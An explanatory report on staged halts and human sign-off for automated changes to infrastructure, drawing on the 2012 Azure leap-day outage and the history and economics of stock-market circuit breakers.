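# Staged halts and human sign-off for automated changes to critical infrastructure

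## The parts of a staged halt, shown in one cloud outage

A staged halt stops an automated system in steps. As the system's changes add up or their effects get worse, the halt first slows the system, then pauses it until a person approves, and finally stops it. Operators of power grids, water plants and cloud services have reason to want one because their machines make more changes than staff can check one by one. Here, an automated change is any change a machine makes to a system's settings, software or equipment without a person approving that particular change. Examples include moving a program from a failing server to a healthy one and adjusting a pump's settings.

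American law defines critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health and safety. That wording dates from 2001 and is still law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The European Union's directive on critical entities treats infrastructure as critical if an essential service needs it. Its list of sectors includes electricity, drinking water, cloud computing and data centres. The European definition is more useful for designing a halt, because a halt that leaves a city without water has failed even if every pump is undamaged.

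A staged halt has six parts. The first is a count of either the automated changes or the failures that follow them. The second is a threshold, the count at which a step of the halt takes effect. When the count is of changes, the number that the system may make before a person must approve more is called its change budget. The third part is the fallback mode, a simpler way of running the infrastructure while the automation is stopped. The fourth is the handover, which gives people control and the time and information they need to act. The fifth is the sign-off, a named person's recorded decision that a change, or the return of the automation, may go ahead. The sixth is the restart of the automation.

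Stock exchanges have their own version, called a circuit breaker, which pauses trading when prices move past a set limit. The term also refers to an electrical device that interrupts excessive current and a software pattern in which a program stops calling a service that keeps failing. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) uses it for a language model training method that redirects a model's internal representations away from harmful output. This method doesn't count changes or hand over to a person.

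### The leap-day bug

All six parts appear in the outage of Microsoft's cloud platform, Windows Azure, between 28 February and 1 March 2012, though some were flawed. Microsoft published a detailed account that March, signed by Bill Laing, the platform's head of engineering. The times below are Pacific Standard Time.

Azure ran its customers' applications on virtual machines, software imitations of a computer that run on a physical server. Microsoft grouped the servers into clusters of about 1,000, each under a program called the Fabric Controller. When a server failed, the Fabric Controller rebuilt its virtual machines on healthy servers without asking anyone, a routine that Microsoft called service healing. Two smaller programs took part in this: a guest agent inside each virtual machine and a host agent on each server. (Neither was an AI agent.)

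The guest agent in a new virtual machine first created a one-year certificate, which it needed to connect to the host agent. The code set the expiry date by adding one to the year of the current date. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so the guest agent could not create the certificate and shut down.

When no connection arrived within 25 minutes, the host agent reinitialised the virtual machine's operating system and restarted it, but the connection timed out again. After three timeouts in a row on a machine that had not yet run any customer code, the host agent reported the server's hardware as faulty. Microsoft's engineers had designed it this way because they expected a software fault to produce an error message. The Fabric Controller then moved the server into a state called "Human Investigate", and service healing rebuilt its virtual machines on other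 servers. Each rebuilt machine failed to create the new certificate it needed, and eventually the host agent on another healthy server reported that server as faulty too.

The automatic repair was therefore spreading the fault. This stopped when the cluster entered a fallback mode, which Microsoft had built for software bugs that cascade from server to server. The Fabric Controller counted the servers in its cluster that were in the Human Investigate state, and when the count reached a threshold (Microsoft's account does not give the figure), the whole cluster went into a similar state. The Fabric Controller then stopped the software updates it had started itself and switched off service healing, but virtual machines that were already running kept running.

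The bug took effect at 4:00 PM on 28 February, which was midnight in Universal Time. Many clusters were in the middle of a platform software update, so they hit the bug immediately and reached the threshold at 5:15 PM, after three timeouts, or 75 minutes. The bug spread more slowly in the other clusters. Alarms from the updating clusters went to operations staff, who became aware of the problem at 5:45 PM, according to Laing (2012) in *Windows Azure Service Disruption Update*, a short statement he posted during the outage. Developers identified the bug at 6:38 PM. The handover, from automatic halt to diagnosis, took 83 minutes, during which service healing could not make matters worse in the halted clusters.

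At 6:55 PM staff disabled service management in every cluster in the world, which Microsoft had never done before. Service management is the set of functions customers use to deploy, update, stop and scale their applications. The halt had now widened in stages from single servers to whole clusters and then to one function of the entire platform, and only the last stage needed a human decision.

The damage prevented by the automatic halt can't be measured, because there is no comparable outage without one. The halt plausibly prevented a lot, since the virtual machines on each server marked as faulty would otherwise have moved to other servers and could have spread the failure. Most applications with more than one virtual machine stayed available at reduced capacity. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Azure Suffering Major Outage* (2012) reported Microsoft's statement during the outage that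 it affected fewer than 3.8 percent of hosted services. That figure can hardly include customers who had lost only service management, since every customer had lost that. The damage was still not trivial for those affected. ITPro's *Windows Azure failed the leap year test* describes the British government's new online store for cloud services as offline for several hours.

Microsoft later acknowledged that the halt also had a weakness. Its count began only after 75 minutes of silent failure, and it classified a software bug as broken hardware. The threshold still worked because failing servers can be counted without knowing why they fail, which is a good part of the value of such a count.

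### The repair that made things worse

The staff's first repair went well. They had a plan by about 10:00 PM and a corrected guest agent at 11:20 PM, and they finished testing it in a test cluster at 1:50 AM. They also tried it on virtual machines that ran some of Microsoft's own applications. They then installed it in one production cluster, and sent it to the others only after that installation succeeded at 2:11 AM. In a staged rollout like this one, engineers release a change to a small part of a system first, and to larger parts after checks.

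Seven clusters needed a different fix because they had only just begun the platform update when the bug struck, and their servers held a mixture of old and new software. Staff decided to return the servers to the older host agent, with a corrected guest agent. They tried this on one server, where the virtual machines started and seemed healthy. Updating a whole cluster normally takes many hours, because the standard procedure limits how much of each customer's application can be down at one time. The staff were confident in their test, so they skipped that procedure and used what Microsoft calls a "blast" update, which changes every server at once.

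The package contained a networking component that was written for the newer host agent and did not work with the older one. The single-server test had not covered network connections. At 2:47 AM the update disconnected every virtual machine in the seven clusters, including those that the leap-day bug had never touched. This affected about 7,000 servers, at roughly 1,000 per cluster. The clusters also held major deployments of an access-control service and a messaging service that other applications relied on, so the damage spread beyond the seven clusters. According to Laing's first statement, most customers had their service back by 2:57 AM, ten minutes after the update disconnected the machines. Most customers could have had service while these clusters were down, so anyone watching a platform-wide average that night could have believed that the recovery was on course.

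Staff had a corrected package ready to test at 3:40 AM, and this time they checked the network. They sent it to all servers at once again at 5:40 AM, and it worked. The clusters were largely back by 8:00 AM, but some servers were corrupted, and staff spent the rest of the day restoring them by hand. Microsoft reported all services healthy at 2:15 AM on 1 March, more than 34 hours after the bug first took effect.

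The halt limited the first failure, but the staff who then took over caused a second. The mechanism restricted automated changes but put no comparable limit on staff, who could change seven clusters in one action after one incomplete test. Microsoft blamed "our eagerness to get the fix deployed". It mentioned no named person who had to approve the blast update and no list of checks for that person to complete. Staff were under real pressure because a slow rollout prolonged the trouble for customers. But a blast update to one cluster would have taken little time and confined the mistake to a seventh of the servers.

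Microsoft met the same problem again thirteen years later. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes two failures of the network through which internet traffic enters Azure. On 7 October 2025 a defect produced faulty configuration data, and an automatic protection system stopped it from spreading. On 9 October engineers manually cleaned up the stuck data in a way that bypassed the protection, and the data spread. Availability suffered mainly in Europe (about 6 percent) and Africa (about 16 percent). Microsoft has since required such cleanups to go through the same stages and health checks as any other change.

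Stages alone would not have been enough either. On 29 October faulty data passed every check of a staged rollout and spread worldwide before causing crashes, because the process that failed ran after the checks had finished. This time Microsoft blocked all further configuration changes and restored the network gradually to avoid overloading the servers that returned first, according to its statement in The Stack's *Azure network outage*.

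### Why acceptable changes add up to harm

During service healing on 28 February, the Fabric Controller moved virtual machines from servers that appeared to have failed to servers that worked. Each move was sensible by itself, but repeating the moves caused harm that inspecting any single one would not have revealed.

Changes can also compete for a shared resource. In a case described in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a temporary restriction had paused routine updates to a group of network gateways, which connect customers' networks to Azure. On 30 September 2026, after the restriction expired, many of the updates resumed within a short period, and the restarting gateways all requested their configuration from shared regional services. An earlier, unrelated change had slowed those services' handling of such requests. Microsoft names this combination as the main cause of nearly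 six hours of intermittent failures in at least 33 regions.

In a power grid, the shared thing can be a physical quantity such as voltage. In the half hour before the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, oscillations ran through the grid. EPRG (2026), the energy policy research group at Cambridge, lists the usual remedies, which include connecting more lines and reducing flows between areas. Operators did both, reconnecting ten 400-kilovolt lines and cutting exports to France. Each step helped against the oscillations but also raised the voltage further, because the more lightly loaded lines consumed less reactive power, the component of alternating current that governs voltage. Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* also reports that the measures raised the voltage. An uncontrolled rise in voltage then set off the blackout. The official inquiry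 by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found many interacting factors, so these steps alone were not to blame. People decided on them, but the physical effects would have been the same if a machine had.

A change budget is the obvious answer to accumulation, and Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, writes one down for military AI agents. Each action $a_j$ gets a score $\iota(a_j)$ between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the scores accumulate:

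$$I_C(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \iota(a_j)$$

When the total reaches a budget $I_B$ set by a commander, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. In Sahoo's worked example, eight drones have a budget of 5 each, which adds up to 40, but the group has a budget of only 25. Every drone can therefore be within its own budget while the group is over its budget. The proposal is untested. As the gateway case shows, a plain sum also misses harm that arises only when two changes interact, because it adds up what each change would do alone.

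### Staged halt, approval of every action, and emergency stop

Two simpler mechanisms do part of the same job. One is to have a person approve every action. Makers of AI agents often choose this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 systems that ask for approval during operation, and most of them ask about each command or call. The known problem is fatigue. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the dilemma that users approve by reflex when they get too many requests, but the agent can do irreversible damage when they get too few. The Azure outage points to another problem, which would remain even if the approver never tired. Someone asked to approve each act of service healing would have seen the same reasonable request every time and would have been right to grant it, at least until they counted how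 many they had approved.

The other mechanism is a single emergency stop. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a highest level of autonomy at which the user can only read the agent's logs and press an off switch. It lists what happens after someone presses the switch as an open question. For infrastructure, most of the difficulty comes after the stop. In the 2012 outage, the closest thing to an emergency stop was Microsoft's worldwide shutdown of service management, which protected running applications but prevented customers from changing any of them. Microsoft later promised finer controls.

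| | When a person decides | What keeps running | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Before each change | Everything except the change in question | Reflexive approval; nobody sees the total |
| Emergency stop | When someone notices trouble | Whatever can run without the automation | Comes late and stops useful work too |
| Staged halt | When a count passes a threshold | The fallback mode planned for that step | Misses a single disastrous change below the threshold |

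Recent designs for AI agents that operate infrastructure contain parts of a staged halt. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run computer networks, treats a budget as the point at which an agent must stop, call a person or undo its work. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), on agents that manage clusters of servers, describes a mechanism that hands an incident to a person after repairs of the same object fail repeatedly, or when a change does not improve the signal that prompted it. Under a repeated-failure rule, someone might have been called about the leap-day bug well before the third timeout.

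The same design still requires approval for each change to a live system and forbids deletions there outright. This is sensible because a staged halt works only if harm builds up gradually enough to be counted, and an agent can delete a database in one step.

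## How stock exchanges halt trading, and what happened when they did

A fall in share prices also builds up from many individually sensible actions. Since 1988, American exchanges have had circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall steeply. Regulators rewrote the rules after most of the several emergencies since then, so the history of circuit breakers helps show which design choices go wrong.

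### Market-wide halts and single-stock halts

A market-wide halt stops trading in all American stocks and stock options at once. It depends on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. If the index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading pauses for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent brings another 15-minute pause, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. Each step can take effect only once a day, and the two pauses do not apply after 3:25 PM. (Times in this section are local.)

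A single-stock halt covers one company or fund. Nobody may trade the stock outside a price band, which usually extends 5 percent either side of its average price over the last five minutes. If no trade is possible inside the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock halts all trading in it for five minutes, according to IFLR's *US market circuit breakers*.

Market-wide halts start automatically, without a human decision. Connault (2020), in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)*, describes how the signal reaches the exchanges. An index company publishes the value of the S&P 500 every second, and a central data service notifies the exchanges when the index has passed a threshold. Each exchange then halts the stocks it lists and sends one message per stock. Other exchanges trade the same stocks, and many of them stop trading a stock only when they receive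 the message about it. On 9 March 2020, the electronic exchange NYSE Arca matched a small trade in eBay more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, which lists eBay, had halted it. Connault considers such delays largely harmless.

### The reopening auction

Trading restarts with an auction on the exchange that lists the stock. During the halt, this exchange still accepts and cancels orders but does not match them, so some buyers may be offering more than some sellers are asking. In normal trading, the exchange would match those orders at once. When the halt ends, the exchange combines the waiting orders with others placed specifically for the auction. It finds the single price at which the most shares can change hands, and every trade in the auction takes place at that price.

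In Connault's example from 9 March 2020, the highest bid for QQQ, a fund that tracks large Nasdaq companies, was $205 just before trading restarted, and the lowest asking price was $187. Buyers wanted about 25,000 shares at prices above $193, and sellers offered about 25,000 at prices below it. On those orders alone, the auction price would be close to $193, and the buyer who bid $205 would pay $193 like everyone else.

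A trading halt therefore has a count, a threshold and a restart, but nobody has to sign off that the cause of the fall is understood. Traders get time to reconsider and the auction collects their decisions, but not all of them can see the waiting orders. The consolidated data feed that covers all exchanges provides almost no updates during a market-wide halt, so traders need the exchanges' own feeds to follow those orders.

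### October 1987 and October 1997

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or almost 23 percent. The next day heavy selling led to many improvised halts in single stocks. Around midday, major options exchanges and several futures exchanges also suspended trading without coordinating. Stock index futures are contracts on the future level of an index, and traders use them alongside stocks, so a fall in one market quickly spreads to the other.

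A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded in January 1988 that planned, coordinated halts were far better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the American futures and securities regulators, recounts this history. The first rules took effect in October 1988 and stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. The regulators wanted to give people time to learn about a fall and respond to it, not to prevent the market from reaching a lower level.

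The government working group that proposed the two thresholds chose them to match falls of about 12 and 20 percent, and expected quarterly reviews to keep them at those percentages. The Dow rose over the following years, but the thresholds stayed the same until early 1997, when they were raised to 350 and 550 points. The regulators had already halved the length of the halts in 1996.

On 27 October 1997 the Dow was down 350 points at 2:36 PM, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. After trading resumed at 3:06 PM, prices fell rapidly, and the Dow reached the 550-point threshold at 3:30 PM, which closed the market half an hour early. The Dow had previously closed at about 7,715, so 350 points was a fall of only 4.5 percent and 550 points a fall of 7.1 percent. The first halt was meant for a 12 percent fall but took effect at well under half of that, even though its threshold had been raised. The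 thresholds were also so close together that the Dow fell from one to the other in 24 minutes of trading.

Exchanges and regulators broadly agreed afterwards that a 7 percent fall had not justified closing the market. In April 1998 they moved to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent, which the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) converted into points each quarter. To avoid another early close, they also decided that a 10 percent fall after 2:30 PM would no longer stop trading.

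### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The 1998 rules were still in force on 6 May 2010. Stocks had been falling all day on news of the European debt crisis. According to the SEC, the securities regulator, the Dow was down about 3.9 percent at 2:42 PM and 9.16 percent five minutes later. No market-wide halt took effect, because the fall stopped short of 10 percent. Under the exception made in 1998, even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading at that hour. Connault reports a consensus afterwards that a halt would have been better.

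Trading did pause in the futures market. CME, the exchange that runs it, had a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next order. If the latest price would set off a chain that moved the main S&P 500 futures contract more than 6 points, CME's system paused trading in that contract for five seconds.

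The five-second halt began at 2:45:28 PM, after the contract had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. Duffy (2010) testified to the Senate on CME's behalf that trading resumed at 1056.75 and that the price rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes. According to the regulators' final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010, quoted in Drum, 2010), selling pressure partly eased and buying interest increased during the halt.

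A five-second pause is too short for a person to learn anything, but it gives trading programs time to send new orders, which may have been all the market lacked in 2010. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators concluded that the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news.

Individual stocks had no common safeguard of this kind. About 14 percent of securities fell much further than the market, and some traded at one cent. Those trades were made at stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that professional dealers post without expecting anyone to use them. Sellers were still trading at stub quotes between 2:50 and 2:55 PM, more than four minutes after the futures had begun to recover.

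The NYSE had its own mechanism, which briefly slowed trading in a stock after a sharp move, but other exchanges went on trading the same stock at full speed. According to the preliminary report, some people argued that this sent sellers' orders to exchanges with fewer buyers, which made the falls worse. Others thought that the slowdown had brought in buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The regulators had not settled the question when they published that report in May 2010, but the design had a clear problem, because one exchange could not slow trading in a stock across the market while a dozen others kept trading it.

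In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of single-stock halts that applied across exchanges. On 31 May 2012 it approved the current price bands and revised market-wide halts, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. The revision set the thresholds at 7, 13 and 20 percent and replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500 as the reference index.

### 24 August 2015

The new rules had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015. Before the stock market opened, S&P 500 futures fell to their 5 percent limit, and trading in them paused from 9:25 to 9:30 AM, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Stocks then opened amid heavy selling. SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, was down 7.8 percent by 9:35 AM, but by 9:40 it had risen above its opening price.

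The 7 percent threshold for a market-wide halt was reasonable, but the halt did not take effect because the official index relied partly on out-of-date prices and fell only 5.2 percent. The NYSE opens stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 AM it had opened just 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies it lists. Until a stock opened there, the index used its closing price from the previous Friday, even if other exchanges were already trading it. At current prices, SPY's holdings were down 8 percent, according to the SEC's summary, reposted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

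The single-stock halts took effect 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports that 1,058 of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like stocks. These products averaged more than three halts each, while 80 percent of such products had none. A fund's price normally stays near the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They can't do this reliably when the fund is halted or many of its holdings have not opened. One financial adviser had placed orders to sell his clients' funds if they fell 15 percent, but the sales went through at losses of 30 percent. By midday most prices were back near their earlier levels.

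Late openings can't be the whole explanation. QQQ also swung violently, although all its Nasdaq-listed stocks had opened on time.

The way trading restarted was part of the problem. NYSE Arca, which lists most of these funds, required the price in its reopening auctions to fall within a set range, called a collar. When a fund's price had dropped far below the value of its holdings, the collar could prevent a single auction from bringing it back to that value. The SEC found that Arca's auctions left many orders unexecuted, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, which adds that the collars slowed the funds' recovery. A fund that resumes trading with many unfilled orders is likely to hit its price band again, which would help explain the repeated halts.

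ICI, the American fund industry's association, argued that the halts had worked but the reopenings had not. It had an interest in blaming trading rules instead of its members' products, but the SEC's findings on the auctions support its argument.

Arca filed a rule change to its collars that December (Federal Register, 2015). A further amendment, which the SEC approved in January 2017, extends a single-stock pause until the listing exchange has reopened the stock, unless a technical fault prevents it (Federal Register, 2017). The exchange can extend the pause five minutes at a time, and it widens the collar with each extension, as NYSE explains in its testing notes. The pause can now last until buyers and sellers have found a price, whereas trading could previously restart with many orders still unmet.

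### China in January 2016

China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016. The rule paused trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5 percent, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 percent. Trading stopped that same day and again on 7 January, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

The two Chinese steps were 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 in the United States. Anyone who still held shares after the pause knew that a small further fall would prevent them from selling until the next day, so they had good reason to sell at once. Economists call this rush to sell the magnet effect. Whether it occurred in China is a statistical question, but the designers could have foreseen the risk, because the American market had crossed a similar gap in 24 minutes in 1997.

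### The four American halts of March 2020

The S&P 500 first triggered the 2012 thresholds during the coronavirus panic, on 9 March 2020, and did so again on 12, 16 and 18 March. Each time, the index fell 7 percent and trading stopped for 15 minutes, but the fall did not reach the next threshold of 13 percent before the afternoon cut-off. Connault, who works at the exchange IEX, studied mainly the 9 March halt, the first market-wide halt in more than twenty years, and judged that trading stopped and restarted smoothly.

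He also found that the measurement problem of 2015, when old prices had prevented a halt, recurred in 2020 and delayed one by four minutes. On 9 March 2020, SPY was down 7 percent by about 9:10 AM in premarket trading. An index built on current prices would have halted the market at 9:30:01. The official index opened only 3.6 percent down, because it still counted many NYSE stocks at the previous day's price, and it did not reach the threshold until 9:34:13. When the halt ended, 28 of the NYSE's S&P 500 stocks had yet to make their first trade of the day that counts for the index.

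James Angel, a finance professor whom IFLR interviewed, thought most of these halts were unnecessary because traders had already watched futures fall overnight and been through an opening auction, and a halt minutes later only led to another auction. He would measure the fall from the opening auction instead of the previous close. Under that rule, however, a market could open far down and fall another 6 percent without a halt.

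Connault left open whether 15 minutes is the right length. Computers don't need that long to run an auction, so the extra time is useful only if people use it. He saw some signs that they did, such as many orders disappearing together for no visible market reason, but he couldn't tell from his data whether people had cancelled them.

### Korea and Thailand in 2026

The most heavily used trading halts of 2026 are in South Korea, and they come in stages. In the first stage, called a sidecar, the exchange suspends program trading (orders sent by computer programs, often for many stocks at once) for five minutes, but people can continue to trade. On the main market, Kospi, a sidecar starts when index futures move 5 percent from the previous close and stay there for a minute. If the Kospi index itself falls 8 percent and stays there for a minute, the exchange stops all trading for 20 minutes.

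The two stages can be hours apart. On 7 July 2026 the exchange suspended program selling at 10:23 AM and all trading at 1:51 PM, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026), which counts the full halt as Kospi's sixth of the year and twelfth ever. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that the year's total had reached eight by 29 July. That is more than the six halts in all the years before 2026.

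Sidecars were far more frequent. *Do Korea's sidecars still work?* (Im, 2026) counts 49 on Kospi and 32 on the smaller Kosdaq market by 23 September. Kospi had 26 in all of 2008. The rules date from 2001, and the experts Im cites want them revised. One objection is that a five-minute pause may do little now that algorithms do much more of the trading. Another is that the trigger can't distinguish a real disturbance from a brief gap between futures and stock prices. The counts alone don't prove the thresholds wrong, since Korea's stock market had been the most volatile in the world earlier in the year. But traders who meet a pause more than once a week will probably treat it as routine. The United States abolished its sidecars in 1999.

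Both Korean markets halted trading again on 15 October 2026. UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026) describes the pause, which is stricter than the American one. Traders may cancel orders but not place new ones, and a ten-minute auction follows. Kosdaq closed down 7.65 percent. The next day it rose so fast that the exchange again suspended program trading there, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026).

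| Market-wide rules | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1988 | 250 points (about 12%): 1 hour | 400 points (about 20%): 2 hours | None |
| United States, October 1997 | 350 points (4.5%): 30 minutes | 550 points (7.1%): 1 hour | None |
| United States, 1998 | 10%: up to 1 hour | 20%: up to 2 hours, or rest of day | 30%: rest of day |
| United States, approved 2012 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of day |
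| China, January 2016 | 5%: 15 minutes | 7%: rest of day | None |
| South Korea, 2026 | 8%: 20 minutes | 15%: further pause | 20%: rest of day |
| Thailand, 2026 | 8%: 30 minutes | 15%: 30 minutes | 20%: 1 hour |

Thailand's exchange halted trading at 12:18 PM on 4 March 2026, after its index fell 8.01 percent. Conflict in the Middle East had driven up the price of imported gas, and investors were selling shares in power producers, according to The Nation Thailand's *SET triggers circuit breaker after 8.01% plunge* (2026). The morning session ended at 12:30 PM anyway, so the rest of the pause fell during the midday break.

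The exchange halted index futures, index options and single-stock futures in the same minute, according to the Thai news site MGR Online (2026). Linked markets lacked this coordination in 1987. The exchange also asked its member firms to keep program trading off for the rest of the day after the restart, so that people could trade before automated trading resumed the next morning.

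## Whether trading halts help, and what carries over to infrastructure

Economists have disagreed about trading halts since exchanges introduced them. Supporters say a pause gives buyers time to return. Critics say traders who see a halt coming hurry to sell before it, which helps to trigger it. Anyone who designs a halt with a known threshold has to consider this problem, called the magnet effect. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, describe nearly three decades of research on halts as mixed, leaning slightly against halts.

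### Why a pause might bring buyers back

In *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, Greenwald and Stein (1991) trace crashes to a limitation of ordinary orders. A market order buys immediately at the available price, while a limit order buys only at a stated price or better. Neither lets traders make a purchase depend on everything they would want to know, such as how many others are buying.

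Suppose a flood of sell orders pushes a share from $100 to $90, and an investor believes it is worth $97. If she places a market order, she can't tell what she will pay, because the price may move a long way before her order arrives. A limit order at $88 caps what she pays, but she will get the shares only if the price keeps falling, and it may be falling because of bad news she hasn't heard. So she and other buyers wait, and the price falls further than the news justifies. In Greenwald and Stein's models, a large enough flood of orders pushes prices far from where they would be if everyone had full information.

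A halt gives an investor time to see whether other buyers have turned up before she places an order in the reopening auction. Trading is slower, but orders are based on better information. This is worthwhile when a flood of sell orders made the share price fall, but if it fell because the company is worth less, the halt only delays the new price.

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some market falls to bank runs, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to. It describes the trading halt as the standard tool against such runs, but a poorly understood one.

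Halts can also help even if traders don't change their minds. In the second half of 1968, American stock exchanges closed every Wednesday because clerks could not keep up with the paperwork and were making more errors, according to Moser's *Circuit breakers* (1990). Kodres makes a similar case for modern halts in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*. They give clearing houses, which guarantee that both sides of a trade will pay, time to check their members' finances and ask for more collateral.

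### Why an expected halt might make a fall worse

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) presents the best-known model of the magnet effect. The model has two trading periods and includes traders who need to trade for reasons unrelated to the price, such as a fund that must raise cash. The fund would normally sell half its shares now and half later, since smaller orders move the price less. If the price is close to the threshold for a trading halt, the fund might be unable to sell the second half, so it sells everything now. When many traders do this, the price moves further and is more likely to reach the threshold. The traders also get worse prices than if they had spread out their sales.

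Subrahmanyam then adds a second, smaller market that halts with the main one. Some traders move to the smaller market before the halt, and prices there become more variable. Prices in the main market become less variable, but it becomes harder to trade there.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, find a magnet effect even among traders who have no outside need for cash. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. The market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls a set percentage below its opening level.

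Let $S_A$ be the price if everyone held group A's beliefs and $S_B$ the price if everyone held group B's. Without a halt, the actual price $S$ lies between them and depends on each group's share of total wealth, $w_A$ and $w_B$:

$$\frac{1}{S} = \frac{w_A}{S_A} + \frac{w_B}{S_B}$$

When the market closes, the price becomes the lower of the two:

$$S = \min(S_A, S_B)$$

The difference comes from the optimists' debts. While the market is open, optimists can sell shares as the price falls and repay what they owe. Once it closes they can't sell, and a bad enough dividend would leave them unable to repay. They therefore have to sell shares and clear their debts before the close. Only the pessimists can buy those shares, and they will do so only at a price that matches their lower valuation.

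Suppose the optimists think the share is worth $100, the pessimists think it is worth $90, and the pessimists own a tenth of the wealth. The formula gives a price of about $98.90 in normal trading, but the price at the close is $90. If the pessimists own half the wealth, the normal price is about $94.70, so the drop to $90 is smaller. This is why Chen and colleagues find, surprisingly, that halts add more volatility when pessimists are few.

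The prospect of a trading halt affects prices well before the halt happens. Optimists borrow less as the price nears the threshold, which lowers the price and makes it more volatile. The effect is stronger early in the day, when a halt would last longer. The prospect of a halt also makes the price more likely to reach the threshold within a given time. This increase is negligible when the price is far from the threshold, grows as it gets closer, and disappears when the price is so close that it would almost certainly have reached the threshold anyway.

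The model implies that data from a period without halts will understate how likely a threshold is to take effect, so a designer may set it too tight. A tight threshold reduces the number of days with extremely large price ranges but produces more days with moderately large ones.

These results depend heavily on what the models assume about the market. Chen and colleagues deliberately model a market with no imperfections, where a halt has nothing to fix and can only do harm. They present it as a benchmark to which others should add imperfections. Kodres finds the same pattern across the theoretical literature: halts do damage in most models that compare them with smooth, unimpeded trading, but look better in models where traders have different information. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well markets work during a crash, which theory alone can't settle.

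### What researchers found around real halts

The published version of the same work, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), adds an empirical test, which Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. The researchers used records of individual trades in the main S&P 500 futures contract from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, trading volume grew, sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose at an increasing rate.

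This matches the model, but the size of the day's fall could also explain it. Before the first halt of a day, the distance to the threshold is 7 percentage points minus the fall so far. A market close to the threshold has therefore already fallen sharply, and markets are volatile on such days whether or not a halt is near.

China's rule lasted only four trading days, so researchers can partly get around this problem by comparing similar falls with and without it. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, used second-by-second records of Chinese stock index futures to compare 2,700 minutes from the ten trading days before the rule with 624 minutes from the four days under it. They left out everything after the first halt on each day. One of the four authors works at the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's research institute.

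They found no steady pull towards the threshold. Even in the minutes when the index was closest to it, the futures price fell only about half the time. Ordinary volatility also did not rise significantly as the index neared the threshold.

Jumps, which are sudden price moves too large for recent volatility to explain, did become more frequent. In the main contract, they occurred in 0.48 percent of minutes before the rule and 1.60 percent under it, and their average size grew from 0.08 to 0.21 percent. Under the rule, each percentage point closer to the 5 percent threshold raised the chance of a jump in the next minute by about 1.2 percentage points. Trading volume also increased near the threshold, while the number of contracts on offer at the best prices stayed about the same. This fits Subrahmanyam's account, in which traders rush to act before the halt.

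Jian and colleagues checked whether large falls produce the same pattern without halts by looking at five trading days in June 2015, before China had introduced them. The index fell more than 5 percent on two of those days. They calculated the distance to an imaginary threshold and found no statistically significant link between that distance and jumps.

The study is careful, but its evidence is thin. The main result rests on ten jumps, and the statistical model has 15 explanatory variables. The estimate for June 2015 has the same sign and is almost half as large, and the fact that only one of the two estimates is significant doesn't establish that the periods differ. For one of the other two contracts, the estimate was larger in June 2015, although neither figure was significant. China probably had a magnet effect, but these data are far from proving it.

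A newer paper, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), examines the same two days and also reaches a negative verdict on the Chinese rule. It extends the analysis to effects that passed between China's A-share and B-share markets, which trade in different currencies.

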